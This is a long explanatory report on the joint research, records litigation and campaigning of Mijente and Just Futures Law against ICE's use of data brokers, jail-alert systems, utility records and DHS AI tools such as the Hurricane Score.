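# Mijente and Just Futures Law: joint research and litigation on immigration surveillance

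## The two organizations and how they came to work together

Mijente is a Latinx organizing group in the United States. Just Futures Law (JFL) is a legal organization that supports immigrant and racial justice organizers with litigation, research and policy work. They work together to oppose the use of commercial technology and personal data in immigration enforcement, especially by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports people inside the country. Their work includes lawsuits for government records, a campaign over a data contract in Cook County, Illinois, reports on surveillance (the latest in 2026) and litigation against the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions and the face recognition company Clearview AI. Depending on the project, Mijente may be a plaintiff or an author, and JFL may be counsel or an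 author. Several projects belong to a wider coalition.

Four women launched JFL in 2019, but the cooperation with Mijente goes back to a 2018 report that Mijente and the founders' previous employer commissioned together.

### Arrests in sanctuary cities

Mijente grew out of #Not1More, a campaign against deportations. Batista (2023) dates its founding to 2015, and Mijente (2025) describes a first gathering of nearly 200 Latinx movement leaders in December of that year. The founders wanted a group that worked on more than immigration, though deportation has stayed near the center of its work. Tania Unzueta, a co-founder and now its political director, also co-founded Organized Communities Against Deportations.

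The group's technology campaign, No Tech for ICE, began when organizers could not explain how ICE was picking people up in sanctuary cities, apparently with information from the city and county (Batista, 2025, *The Fight Against Big Tech's Impact on Deportations*). A sanctuary policy is a state or local rule that limits cooperation or information sharing with immigration enforcement. If local officials were obeying such rules, ICE had to be getting the information some other way.

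One way around a sanctuary policy is to get records from data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell access to it. A sanctuary policy typically restrains police officers, jailers and clerks, but it may not restrain a company that already has a copy of their records. The simplest example is from Colorado, where Lackowski, Salgado and Freier (2022) traced the path of jail data for their report, *Sabotaging Sanctuary*. They wrote it in collaboration with Mijente, the Colorado Immigrant Rights Coalition and a Colorado College summer institute. JFL was one of several other groups associated with the report.

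When a deputy books someone into a county jail, the booking goes into VINE, an alert system that the state's sheriffs' association runs to tell crime victims, or anyone else who signs up, when a particular prisoner gets out. Appriss Insights supplies the software and feeds the same real-time data into Justice Intelligence, a product it offers to law enforcement agencies. ICE bought access to Justice Intelligence in 2021 as an add-on to a contract with LexisNexis. News From The States' *Data brokers provide ‘back doors’ for ICE to target immigrants, report says* explains that ICE could then receive an alert when a person on one of its target lists entered a county jail, and agents could be waiting at the release. This did not require a call from a deputy, and it could happen whether or not a court ever convicted the person of anything.

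The same contract gave ICE a version of Accurint, a LexisNexis product for searching personal records, including phone, vehicle, property, court and utility data. An agent who missed the release could therefore still look for an address. ICE also had a second route through the company's platform, which other agencies used too. Some of them, including ones in Denver and El Paso counties, had to contribute their own criminal justice data to a LexisNexis exchange to use the platform.

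A June 2021 ICE document justifying the purchase without full competition is the best evidence that the agency bought the data to replace what local officials had stopped giving it. In the document, which News From The States quotes, ICE wrote that "policy or legislative changes" had increased the number of agencies and governments that would not share real-time information about jailed foreign nationals, and that access to Justice Intelligence was therefore critical.

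It is much less clear whether any of this broke Colorado law. News From The States summarizes state law as preventing both sheriffs and state agencies from sharing personal data with ICE, but the statutes it describes are narrower. A 2019 law stops counties from holding people in jail on ICE's behalf, and a 2021 law stops state agencies from giving immigration authorities non-public identifying information without a court order. Jail bookings come from county sheriffs, and anyone can follow a named prisoner through VINE, but bulk access to mugshots and booking records, matched against a target list, is obviously different from a text alert to one victim. The sheriffs' association replied that it had no way of knowing what ICE did with the system, and ICE said the contract complied with all laws on data collection. LexisNexis sold ICE the access, but sources disagree about who owns Appriss.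 The Colorado Immigrant Rights Coalition's *New Report Shows ICE Uses Data Brokers to Skirt Sanctuary Laws* calls it a LexisNexis subsidiary, while News From The States identifies its owner as Equifax.

The problem extends beyond Colorado. In American Dragnet's *Foreword, May 2025* (2025), Georgetown researchers describe a two-year investigation, with hundreds of public records requests, that found ICE was both accessing state and local records and buying private databases. In January 2025, Somos Un Pueblo Unido (2025), a New Mexico group, released a report with JFL, Mijente and the research firm Empower on the same problem in that state.

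### "Who's Behind ICE?"

At the start of the first Trump administration, Mijente, the National Immigration Project of the National Lawyers Guild and the Immigrant Defense Project commissioned Empower, then called Empower LLC, to find out which companies supplied ICE and how. *Who's Behind ICE?* was published on October 23, 2018. According to the Immigrant Defense Project's announcement, it surveys DHS technology contracts and the lobbying that helped companies win them.

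Accounts of the report's authorship differ. Corbett (2018), in *Tech Companies Are Profiting Off ICE Deportations, Report Shows*, credits Empower with preparing it and the three groups with commissioning it. Paromita Shah, who later became JFL's executive director, lists it among the works she co-authored in the biography attached to her *Witness Testimony* for a congressional shadow hearing in 2026. Unzueta told the same hearing that Mijente had published it together with Shah and Mizue Aizeki. It seems most likely that Empower did the research and people at the commissioning groups shaped the text, which would reconcile these accounts. JFL was not an author because it did not yet exist.

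The report focused mostly on two companies, Palantir and Amazon. Palantir was building ICE's case management software, which lets agents pull records from many databases into a profile of one person, including family and associates. Amazon rented out the servers. According to *New Report Exposes Tech & Data Companies Behind ICE*, a summary for Mijente (Chavez, 2019), DHS's biometric records covered 230 million unique identities, mostly fingerprints but also 36.5 million face records. Amazon held 204 federal authorizations to maintain government data, compared with 150 for Microsoft and 27 for Google.

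Chavez's account already included the argument about sanctuary cities. Local police departments in California also used Palantir systems, so, according to Chavez, a record that an officer entered for local purposes could reach an ICE agent. Over 5,100 law enforcement agencies used COPLINK, a police data-sharing program from the company Forensic Logic that was designed to be compatible with federal immigration databases, so it posed the same problem on a larger scale. This shows what the systems made possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often ICE used the connection to make an arrest. Chavez ends by asking advocates to find out how such tools work in practice.

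Corbett puts DHS's spending on information technology at $6.8 billion, nearly 10 percent of its budget. Chavez says about 10 percent of a $44 billion budget goes to data management, which would be $4.4 billion. The two percentages must be based on different totals or measure different things.

Mijente used the report as campaign material from the first day. That summer its activists had already carried a giant cage labeled "ICE" to the Burning Man festival in Nevada, a favorite of Silicon Valley executives, to press Palantir and Amazon. They demanded, among other things, that Palantir drop a $51 million ICE contract. The report supplied more targets. It led to calls for cities and states to cancel contracts with Palantir and with data brokers that work with ICE, and for technology workers to object from inside their companies. Mijente reasoned that change in Washington was unlikely under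 the first Trump administration, so pressure had to go to local governments and the companies themselves. The #NoTechForICE campaign's *About* page still lists much the same methods: research and exposure, community education, direct action, organizing among tech workers and students, and demands on named companies.

### The launch of Just Futures Law

JFL is linked to the 2018 report through its four founders, who had all worked at the National Immigration Project, according to Just Futures Law's *Our Team* page. Shah was the project's associate director, Sejal Zota was its legal director, and Julie Mao was a senior attorney. Ellen Kemp had run finance and operations there for more than three years. The biographies do not date these posts, so it is unclear whether anyone besides Shah worked on the report.

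Mao, at least, had done this kind of work before. A biography from FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, credits her with legal support for a campaign that ended ICE holds in New Orleans, where she was a lawyer for a workers' center. (An ICE hold is a request that a jail keep someone past their release date until immigration agents arrive.)

Just Futures Law (JFL) was created at the request of organizers, according to its founders. *Join us in building a future beyond deportation and criminalization*, an early appeal for supporters, describes a "critical gap" in the supply of lawyers who would work with organizers and support their campaigns. This is JFL's own account and may overstate the organizers' role in its founding, but JFL did give organizers some formal power over it. Its *About Us* page says that activists and organizers make up its board of directors.

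JFL answers to a wide circle of groups, however, and is not Mijente's law office. In February 2021 its home page, *Transformative Immigration Lawyering*, listed 19 partners and supporters, including Unzueta's other group, Organized Communities Against Deportations. Mijente was not on the list, but its absence means little given how much the two later did together.

### Lawyers who "serve, not direct"

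JFL calls its method movement lawyering and sums it up in the rule that lawyering must "serve, not direct, social movements." In *Movement Lawyering* (2017), the legal scholar Scott Cummings defines it more fully as work in which the lawyer answers to an organized, politically marginalized group and pursues the goals that group sets, both in court and outside it. Besides litigating, the lawyer may research policy, draft legislation, teach people their rights and advise organizers on where a company or an official is open to pressure.

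This departs from an older model of public interest law, in which lawyers picked an issue, found a suitable plaintiff and asked a court for a ruling. Critics said that model left major political decisions to lawyers whom nobody could hold to account. Cummings illustrates the alternative with a 2003 case in which a law school clinic in New York sued a restaurant chain for unpaid wages. The clinic planned the suit with an organizing group that was pressing the same chain to change its workplaces. The lawsuit supported the campaign, and the organizers could monitor the lawyers.

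The rule implies a rough division of labor between Mijente and JFL. Organizers hear from the people ICE is looking for, choose which company or government body to pressure, and bring members who are willing to be plaintiffs. Lawyers request records, draft legal claims and work out what a contract or statute permits. The Colorado research shows how a question passes from organizers to lawyers. Siena Mann of the Colorado Immigrant Rights Coalition told the Daily Dot that community members had been calling to ask how ICE knew what car they drove or where they worked. The organizers suspected a data source but could not name it until contract research identified it.

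In practice the two organizations' jobs overlap. Mijente analyzes contracts itself, as it did in Cook County. JFL does policy advocacy and writes reports, and it worked with Mijente to launch TakeBackTech, a fellowship that trains advocates to do research under the direction of grassroots groups. Shah, in an interview for JFL's funder Luminate, said one lesson of the early years was how much it matters to put technical findings in a form organizers can use. JFL sometimes describes its lawyers as more than support for organizers. In Justice Power's *Just Futures Law* profile they are "co-designers and co-strategists" with their partner organizations, which implies a say in where the campaign goes. This is a looser rule than "serve, not direct," but it is probably a more accurate picture of how experienced surveillance lawyers work with organizers.

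### When the client and the campaign want different things

The harder problem is that a lawyer's first duty is to the client. Cummings describes low-wage workers who want to settle their claims while organizers want to keep pressuring the employer. The same conflict could arise in a surveillance case. For example, a data broker might offer to delete a plaintiff's file and pay her if she keeps the terms confidential. She may have good reason to accept, but the campaign would get no public documents, no precedent and no change to the company's contract with ICE.

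Her lawyers could not refuse on the movement's behalf. They also could not easily solve the problem in advance by having her promise to settle only on terms the organizers approve. Cummings notes that courts are skeptical of such waivers, particularly from clients without independent legal advice. The usual precaution is to discuss the issue before filing, so that people who join the case understand the campaign and mostly share its aims.

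The interests of a campaign and an individual plaintiff can also differ when a case is lost. *Guidance for lawyers building relationships with social movements* advises lawyers to be willing to lose, because a failed case may still create openings for organizing. Those openings can make the loss acceptable to a campaign, but a plaintiff who wanted her data deleted still doesn't get that.

Making the organization the client removes some of this conflict, because the campaign's goals are then the client's goals. But immigrant communities disagree internally about goals and tactics, so a lawyer who takes instructions from one organization takes a side, even if no one intends it. Cummings considers that choice unavoidably political and thinks movement lawyering reframes the old accountability problem without solving it. JFL's rule settles who should lead when lawyers and organizers disagree,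 but it helps much less when an individual client disagrees with both.

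## Obtaining government records and using them in campaigns

Mijente and JFL learned much of what they know about ICE's data purchases through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. The law covers only the federal government, so LexisNexis does not have to answer a request, but ICE may have to release its copies of the company's contracts and usage statistics.

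### From a request to a published report

The requester writes to the agency describing the records they want. The agency then has 20 working days to say whether it will release them, or 30 in unusual circumstances. ICE can miss that deadline by months. South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, asked ICE in June 2025 for documents on how its Chicago field office used LexisNexis and Appriss data, and was still waiting in late October.

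Once the deadline passes, the requester can sue in federal court without first finishing an appeal inside the agency. The two sides often agree on a schedule for the agency to release the pages in batches. The agency blacks out whatever it thinks the law exempts, and the judge rules on any redactions the requester still disputes.

News reports in 2017 said ICE was planning a nationwide operation, called Operation Mega, to arrest several thousand immigrants. Several people and organizations requested records about it that September. *National Immigration Project of the National Lawyers Guild v. ICE*, published by Public Citizen, says Public Citizen's lawyers sued on behalf of three of the requesters: the National Immigration Project, Mijente and Detention Watch Network, which campaigns against immigration detention. ICE then agreed to a schedule for producing records and released several thousand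 pages.

Mijente and Detention Watch Network went on without the National Immigration Project to challenge the redactions in one document, a handbook on investigating street gangs. They lost in September 2020, when the court accepted that the deliberative process privilege, which protects an agency's internal discussions before a decision, covered the redacted passages. The ruling probably did little harm to the campaign, because it did not affect the rest of the released records. Those records became a key part of *Blueprint for Terror*, a report by Mijente, Detention Watch Network and JFL. JFL joined only for the report because it did not exist when the others made their requests.

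Before a report can be written from released records, someone has to read them, work out what the agency's abbreviations and spreadsheets mean, and decide what conclusions the numbers can support. In two later suits, JFL published a short fact sheet and many of the underlying records. Organizers could quote the fact sheet, and journalists could check it against the records.

### Four suits compared

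JFL describes its later suits in *JFL v ICE (Data Broker FOIA)*, *CJE et al v. ICE et al (ICE ATD FOIA)* and *Reining in AI Surveillance*. These accounts are less detailed than Public Citizen's, especially on how the cases ended.

| Suit | Plaintiffs | Counsel | Records sought | Result and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Mega (requests in September 2017) | National Immigration Project, Mijente, Detention Watch Network | Public Citizen Litigation Group | ICE's plans for a nationwide arrest operation | Several thousand pages; ICE won the last disputed issue in September 2020 |
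| Data brokers (filed August 19, 2021) | JFL | JFL does not say | How DHS and ICE buy and use data-broker information | Accurint search figures and contract documents; JFL lists no final ruling |
| Alternatives to Detention (filed April 14, 2022) | "CJE et al" | JFL | What data ICE collects on the immigrants it monitors | Records and a fact sheet; JFL lists no final ruling |
| DHS's use of AI (filed October 4, 2024) | Pangea Legal Services and others | JFL does not say | Records on AI and related algorithms across DHS | JFL lists no records or ruling |

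Mijente helped publish the data-broker records, and some accounts also credit it with obtaining them, but JFL names only itself as plaintiff in the suit. The suit also seems to have affected the outcome. ICE's search counts run through September 2021, the month after JFL filed, so the agency must have compiled at least some of the released records after the case began.

Alternatives to Detention is the ICE program for monitoring immigrants outside detention while their cases continue. Some people wear GPS ankle monitors, but more use SmartLINK, a phone app that checks their location and their face or voice. Truthout reports that ICE had more than 190,000 people under electronic monitoring in December 2023. One of them, an asylum seeker from Honduras, was certain that the app followed his every move, while ICE said it could not track people persistently. Only ICE and its contractor know what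 the app collects, so JFL requested the records in September 2021 and sued seven months later. JFL says it acted for "immigrant activists and organizations" but identifies only the first of them, by its initials, so it is unclear whether Mijente was a party.

JFL says it filed the AI suit with Mijente and Pangea Legal Services, a legal aid group for immigrants, to get records on the systems that JFL and Mijente describe in their joint report, *Automating Deportation*.

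### What 1.2 million searches means

The partnership's best-known number came from the data-broker suit. From March through September 2021, ICE ran more than 1.2 million searches in Accurint and generated over 300,000 reports, an average of about 5,600 searches and 1,400 reports a day. Dinesh McCoy, a JFL attorney who worked on the request, told Borderless Magazine that the group had expected a large number but was "actually really shocked" by this one.

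ICE's search total can count the same person more than once. The function ICE used most that year was the Advanced Person Search, according to the *Complaint for Damages, Declaratory, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) that Mijente and four other plaintiffs filed against LexisNexis. The company advertises this function for users who have only old or fragmentary information. An agent may try a maiden name, then a former address, then a relative, and each attempt counts as another search. Two agents may also look up the same person. According to Input's *ICE is conducting millions more LexisNexis searches than it admitted to*, one user ran more than 26,000 searches, which is about 120 a day, including weekends.

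The count can also miss people, because a single Accurint report may list relatives, neighbors and associates whom nobody searched for. The total therefore doesn't show whether ICE looked at 200,000 people or several million. It is even less useful for estimating arrests, because it doesn't cover the later steps, in which an agent has to decide that the person is deportable, find them at the address and detain them.

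Fox News reported that Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that handles smuggling, trafficking and other crimes, made about 118,000 searches in June 2021. Enforcement and Removal Operations, which carries out deportations, made almost 48,000, a bit under 30 percent of the two branches' total that month. The 1.2 million searches should therefore not all be treated as attempts to find someone to deport.

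LexisNexis has defended the contract by pointing to federal policies that focus on threats to national security, public safety and the border. McCoy replied in The Intercept (2022) that neither the number of searches nor the other records showed that ICE limited the tool to serious crime. I think he is right that the volume makes a narrow use hard to believe, but proving broader use would require the reason for each search, which the totals do not include.

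Campaigners used the figure immediately. The Hill's *LexisNexis under growing pressure to sever ties with ICE* described "research breakthroughs" as one reason the campaign had gained ground in 2022. Mijente and its co-plaintiffs cited the searches in their suit against LexisNexis that August. In February 2023 more than 80 organizations signed a letter asking ICE not to renew the contract, but LexisNexis kept it. EPIC (2023), a privacy group that signed the letter, repeated the figure in its announcement.

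Later accounts sometimes overstated the numbers. South Side Weekly wrote that ICE had accessed data on more than 276 million people in seven months. In the complaint, that figure is the number of identities LexisNexis claims to have in its whole database.

### Cook County, Illinois

The records also had figures for individual field offices, which made them useful in local politics. ICE's Chicago office ran more than 13,000 searches in the seven months (one coalition put the number at over 14,000) and generated about 1,800 reports. That is about seven searches per report, compared with four nationally, so offices evidently used the tool differently. The Chicago office also covers other Midwestern states, and its search total does not show how many searches concerned people in Cook County.

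Since 2011, Cook County had limited the information it shared with ICE. But in September 2021, its board approved a contract with Appriss for VINE, the same jail alert system that Colorado uses. A "Risk Solutions" clause lets Appriss share the jail data with third parties, including LexisNexis Risk Solutions, or sell it to them. Mijente found the clause in the contract, and federal records obtained by JFL showed how heavily ICE used the LexisNexis product. Neither the contract nor the federal records show that a particular Cook County booking led to an ICE arrest.

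On April 7, 2022, Commissioner Alma Anaya called for an investigation and a public hearing. Mijente's *How Does ICE Access Our Personal Data to Target Us?* (2022) describes her as the first US legislator to seek an inquiry into ICE's use of data brokers to get around sanctuary rules. At the hearing on July 27, Mijente and JFL testified about the contracts, and about half a dozen county agencies answered questions about their own data sharing. The Illinois Coalition for Immigrant and Refugee Rights' *Chicago Investigates ICE Use of Data Brokers to Skirt Sanctuary Laws* (2022) says the county's jail data could reach LexisNexis as often as every 15 minutes.

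Changing the rules was much harder than getting the hearing. Anaya proposed an amendment to the 2011 ordinance, and by July 2023 Borderless Magazine had reported that it was set for a vote. More than two years later, advocates were still asking the board to close the same loophole. The board renewed the Appriss contract in October 2024 and again on October 23, 2025.

The 2025 vote was 7–0, with 10 commissioners abstaining by voting "present." South Side Weekly called the deal a one-year, $1 million contract, but Cook County's *Amendment No. 2* lists $278,764 for the extra year and a total of about $1.34 million since 2021. The amendment's security terms also refer to Equifax throughout, which supports the accounts that name Equifax rather than LexisNexis as the owner of Appriss.

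County lawyers added one sentence to the contract. It requires Appriss to ensure that its customers do not give ICE access to the county's jail data. This is a real restriction, since it applies to resellers as well as to Appriss itself, but it has obvious weaknesses:

- It names only ICE. Laura Rivera, a JFL attorney, warned that other agencies could still get the data and share their access.
- It gives the county no new way to check compliance. The county may review the company's security policies once a year, but its auditors may not enter the company's systems.
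- Its start date is a bracketed placeholder, and the county's procurement officer signed the amendment only in January 2026, three months after the vote.

Rivera and Mijente's Jacinta González wanted the county to strike the Risk Solutions clause altogether, but they weren't asking it to give up VINE. Anaya said New York City already had an Appriss contract without the clause. If so, the county could have warned victims while keeping the data away from brokers, though it might have had to pay more. Commissioner Bridget Gainer asked whether the county was paying less because it let the company sell the data.

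In July 2026 Unzueta, testifying alongside Shah, said Mijente had spent six years uncovering the loophole and that local advocates were only now close to closing it. She said the contract allowed data sharing with ICE. By then the new sentence prohibited that, at least on paper, but advocates still wanted the broader permission to sell to third parties removed.

Most recently, Anaya and Board President Toni Preckwinkle announced a proposed county ordinance on October 21, 2026. According to *Cook County proposes banning data sales to ICE* (Talamonti, 2026), it would stop data brokers from selling personal information they acquire under county contracts and bar the release of that information for immigration enforcement. People could sue companies that broke the rule. The announcement came ten days before the Appriss contract was due to expire. The board had not yet voted on the ordinance,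 so the 2025 renewal is the latest known vote on the issue. Earlier in 2026, the board had approved another $1 million to expand the sheriff's license plate readers.

### The utility-data case

Campaigners got a quicker result on utility records, although it was mostly someone else's work. When people sign up for electricity, water or a phone, they give the company their current name and address. Many of these companies belong to the National Consumer Telecom & Utilities Exchange (NCTUE), which pools customer records for credit checks. Equifax ran the exchange's database for free in return for the right to resell the "credit header" data (the identifying details at the top of a credit file) and keep the revenue. Thomson Reuters, another data broker, sold ICE access to utility records that came through Equifax.

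Utility records gave ICE a way to find people who avoided government offices. Wang, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *American Dragnet*, quote a Thomson Reuters marketing letter that says utility records "may provide the only current and accurate address" for people who are hard to trace. They estimate that ICE could reach the records of over 218 million utility customers. Wyden (2021), in *Senator Wyden Letter to Chopra on Credit Header*, says Equifax could resell data from the exchange on 171 million people. The two numbers probably measure different things, since the first counts customers available through Thomson Reuters and the second counts people in a single source.

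The Washington Post exposed the practice in February 2021, and two members of Congress demanded answers from Equifax and Thomson Reuters that month. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon then investigated. In October the exchange told Equifax to stop selling the data, and Wyden announced the change in December.

Wyden's inquiry looks like the direct cause of the cutoff. Major utilities sat on the exchange's board, but he says their privacy lawyers first learned of the sales when his office called. The utilities risked losing customers and got no share of the revenue, so they had good reason to end the sales once they knew about them. The campaign's own account in Truthout also credits him.

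The researchers and organizers contributed less directly. Georgetown published *American Dragnet* in May 2022, seven months after the exchange acted, so the report cannot have caused the decision, although the investigation behind it had taken two years. Wang and colleagues say they could not have written it without earlier work by JFL, Mijente and several other groups. This is good evidence that JFL and Mijente helped build public knowledge of ICE's data sources, but not that they influenced the exchange's decision.

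The win also did not cover data that Equifax had received before October 2021, which it could keep selling, according to The Hill's *Major utilities agree to stop sharing data with ICE*. Those records could still be used to find people who had not moved. Credit agencies also had header data from other sources. In October 2022 consumer and immigrant groups asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop sales of header data unless the buyer had a purpose that credit reporting law allows (National Consumer Law Center, 2022). By May 2025 the Georgetown researchers were confident that ICE could reach a much larger share of people through driver and utility records than in 2022. They based this on the Trump administration's record on privacy, not on a new measurement.

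## Joint reports on surveillance contracts and government AI

JFL and Mijente also write reports on immigration surveillance as a whole, combining records from their lawsuits with documents the government publishes itself. The two longest are *Automating Deportation* (June 2024), about AI at DHS, and *The Tech Behind ICE* (June 2026), about companies that sell to ICE and to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that polices the border. They produced the second with Surveillance Resistance Lab, whose founder, Mizue Aizeki, had also worked on *Who's Behind ICE?*

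### What each kind of record can show

Procurement records list the agency, the company and a dollar amount. That amount can be what the agency has committed so far or the most it could spend, and the two can differ greatly. In 2025 ICE had 15 contracts for "skip tracing," paying private firms to find people. #NoTechForICE's *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies*, a fact sheet drawn from the 2026 report, puts them at over $55 million, with a potential value of more than $1 billion.

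Neither amount shows how agents use what they bought, and some tools don't appear in the agency's contracts. ICE has no contract with Flock Safety, which runs license plate cameras in over 5,000 communities, but local police have searched Flock's data for ICE thousands of times.

The text of a contract is more informative, though part of it is sales language. LexisNexis promised to help ICE with "identifying potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize." In *Automating Deportation*, Mao, Shah and colleagues (2024) cite this as a sign that the company supplies predictive tools, but acknowledge they don't know what criteria such a tool would use. The clause is good evidence of what LexisNexis offered, but only weak evidence of how ICE uses it.

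Federal agencies also have to publish inventories of their AI uses. These can reveal tools that an agency built itself or bought as part of a larger system, but the agency decides what to list and what counts as AI. Mao and colleagues watched the DHS inventory for months and saw entries appear, change and disappear without explanation. In November 2023 the inventory lost several entries for US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for visas, asylum and citizenship. When a JFL researcher asked why, DHS restored them without giving a reason. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also found inaccuracies in the inventory.

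Policy documents set out what DHS has promised to do, and its privacy assessments sometimes list the data that goes into a tool. The 2012 assessment for ICE's detention software, for example, lists criminal history, disability, family in the household and time at the current address, but does not explain how the software weighs them.

### "Automating Deportation"

Mao and Shah of JFL and Jacinta González of Mijente wrote the 2024 report with two others. Aaron Lackowski, who had traced the jail data in Colorado, was one of the researchers. Earlier work by both groups was mostly about how ICE finds people to arrest. The report's main new finding was that USCIS, which handles about 8 million applications a year, was using AI to help assess them.

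One USCIS tool, Asylum Text Analytics, scanned the written narratives in asylum applications for language that recurred across different people's files. USCIS treated such repetition as a possible sign of plagiarism and therefore fraud. But honest applicants can also have similar passages, perhaps because the same volunteer translated for both. Mao and colleagues add that software for catching cheating students has wrongly flagged the work of non-native English speakers. This is a reason to test the asylum tool, but it doesn't show that the tool had the same bias, since a program that searches for duplicated text may make different mistakes.

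Another tool, Predicted to Naturalize, predicted whether an applicant was eligible for citizenship. USCIS was still developing a tool to predict whether it should approve a visa extension, and it planned another to flag applicants as fraud, public safety or national security threats.

Mao and colleagues do not identify anyone USCIS rejected because of these tools. Such cases would be hard to find, because USCIS did not tell applicants when it had used AI. The report therefore gives strong evidence about which tools existed but much weaker evidence about what harm they had done.

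### The Hurricane Score

The best-known tool in the report is ICE's Hurricane Score, which was missing from the DHS inventory. JFL learned of it through the suit over Alternatives to Detention, ICE's electronic monitoring program. Mao and colleagues say that JFL, Community Justice Exchange and Mijente filed that suit, so Mijente was probably one of the parties not named in JFL's own account.

The score estimates how likely a monitored person is to abscond or otherwise break the program's rules, for example by missing check-ins. ICE and its contractor, BI Inc., appear to recalculate it every week. BI's case management system displays the score and alerts ICE when it changes. A worse score could mean stricter monitoring or a return to detention, but the released records do not include the risk factors, the algorithm's training data or its error rate.

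DHS has replied that people make the decisions and the score only informs them. The records don't contradict this. Mao and colleagues say in some places that ICE uses the score to "make decisions" and in others that the score probably informs them. The second claim is better supported.

But DHS's reply does not answer much of their objection. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a computer's output even when they are bad at judging its quality. An officer with a large caseload may have little time to question a score, and a monitored person who doesn't know about the score cannot point out a mistake. The reply does not include the evidence that would be useful, which is how often officers depart from the score and what happens to the people concerned.

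ICE introduced its older Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 to help decide whom to detain, based on danger to the community and risk of flight. According to Mao and colleagues, ICE changed the software in 2015 and 2017 so that it stopped recommending release for anyone. The problem here was that officials had removed an answer they didn't want, rather than that the tool predicted badly. Civil rights groups sued over the "rigged" tool in 2020. It is also unclear how much either ICE tool relies on AI in the modern sense. The report's summary calls both "seemingly AI-powered," although later passages drop the qualification.

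### Were the tools breaking federal rules?

Mao and colleagues built their demands on the Biden administration's own rules. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the White House budget office followed it in March 2024 with binding instructions to agencies. The instructions presumed that AI for immigration decisions affected people's rights. An agency using such a tool had to:

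- assess its likely effects and monitor it for errors and bias
- consult the public and the people affected
- notify anyone against whom it contributed to a decision, and give them a way to challenge the result
- offer a convenient way to choose a human alternative

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply or stop using the tool. But DHS's chief AI officer, then Eric Hysen, could waive requirements or approve extensions, and could drop the human alternative if it caused the agency "undue hardship."

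Mao and colleagues found no published impact assessments, no notice to applicants and no way to opt out, and called these violations. That was premature for some requirements, because DHS still had almost six months to meet them. Their complaint about the inventory was stronger, because a 2020 executive order already required agencies to publish one, and DHS had left out two tools that ICE used to help decide whom to detain or monitor.

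The legal argument is also in some tension with the groups' wider views. Mao and colleagues write that even an accurate tool would serve a "fundamentally violent mission" in the hands of immigration agencies. On that view, an agency that completed every assessment would still be doing something the groups oppose. The rules set a deadline and a standard that the groups could hold DHS to, but enforcing them would not achieve everything the groups wanted.

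Later in 2024, 142 organizations sent the Homeland Security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, a letter titled *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication*. JFL was the first signatory, and Mijente also signed, along with civil liberties groups, labor unions and churches. The signatories asked DHS to cancel or suspend the tools that did not comply by December 1, and not to grant waivers for tools that affect major immigration decisions. These demands were fairly narrow despite the sweeping title. An organization could support them without opposing all government AI or all deportations, which probably helped the coalition grow so large. In October the campaign also went to court with the suit for DHS's AI records.

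### What DHS stopped using

In December 2024, DHS published a much fuller inventory, with almost 200 AI uses. *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* (Shah, 2025) gives JFL's reading of it. Two of the tools from the 2024 report were missing from the inventory.

| Tool | Agency | Status in the June 2024 report | Outcome by the end of 2024, according to Shah |
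|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Text Analytics | USCIS | In use | Shut down |
| Visa extension prediction | USCIS | In development | Shut down |
| Predicted to Naturalize | USCIS | In use | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and security threat prediction | USCIS | Planned | Not mentioned |
| Hurricane Score | ICE | In use, missing from the inventory | Kept |
| Risk Classification Assessment | ICE | In use, missing from the inventory | Kept |

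Shah credits pressure from national civil rights groups for the closures. This is plausible, since JFL and Mijente had met with DHS officials and the tools ended around the date demanded in the letter. But that date was also the government's deadline for dropping tools that did not comply, and USCIS may have dropped these two to avoid the compliance paperwork. The case for crediting the campaign with the improved inventory is stronger, because DHS answered JFL's inquiries directly and published uses it had never named before.

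Both ICE tools remained in use. The inventory entry for the Hurricane Score indicates that DHS will not disclose the score to the monitored person or their lawyer. DHS also sought extensions for several surveillance tools, including Babel, which monitors social media. It often certified its own compliance instead of using an outside reviewer.

The new inventory was still hard to use. Contract numbers were missing or matched no known order, so researchers could not always tell which company had made a tool. DHS had stopped some of the uses it marked as "retired," but had removed others from the list only because it decided the software was not AI. Shah suspects that many of the retired social media programs are still running, but gives no direct evidence.

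By the time she published the analysis in April 2025, the Trump administration had revoked the executive order and gutted DHS's civil rights office. A 2022 law still required DHS to have policies on AI and civil rights, but the groups had lost the detailed rules on which they had based their 2024 demands. In May 2025, JFL and Mijente published a joint brief on the department's first 100 days under Trump.

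### "The Tech Behind ICE"

Like *Who's Behind ICE?*, the 2026 report covers which companies supply immigration enforcement and how they win contracts. Shah, Aizeki and González were among its authors, and Mijente's Tania Unzueta contributed.

The researchers tracked ICE and CBP contracts with 11 surveillance companies from 2013 to 2026. According to Akram-Boshar's *New Report Highlights Growing Partnership Between Surveillance Tech and ICE* (2026), awards to these companies doubled between 2024 and 2025 to over $310 million, then reached $513 million in 2026.

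Most of the 2026 money seems to have gone to Anduril Industries for work at the border. According to the fact sheet, CBP paid the company $363.4 million in the first half of 2026 for surveillance towers that use machine learning to pick out people and objects. If the fact sheet and the report count money in the same way, that is about 70 percent of the $513 million. ICE awarded Palantir another $97 million, which leaves about $53 million for the other nine companies.

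The total is therefore a poor measure of how much more surveillance ICE bought for use inside the country. Without Anduril, the 2026 figure is about $150 million. Palantir's share rose from $81 million in 2025, but it's unclear whether the combined total for the other nine companies rose or fell.

The comparison with 2025 also depends on whether "2026" means the calendar year or the federal fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The report came out in late June. If it uses the calendar year, the agencies awarded $513 million in less than six months, more than three times the previous year's pace. If it uses the fiscal year, the period is almost nine months and the acceleration is smaller. Neither Akram-Boshar nor the fact sheet specifies which year applies, or whether the totals are committed funds or contract maximums. One large order for towers can also distort a partial year's total,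 so doubling it would not give a reliable annual forecast.

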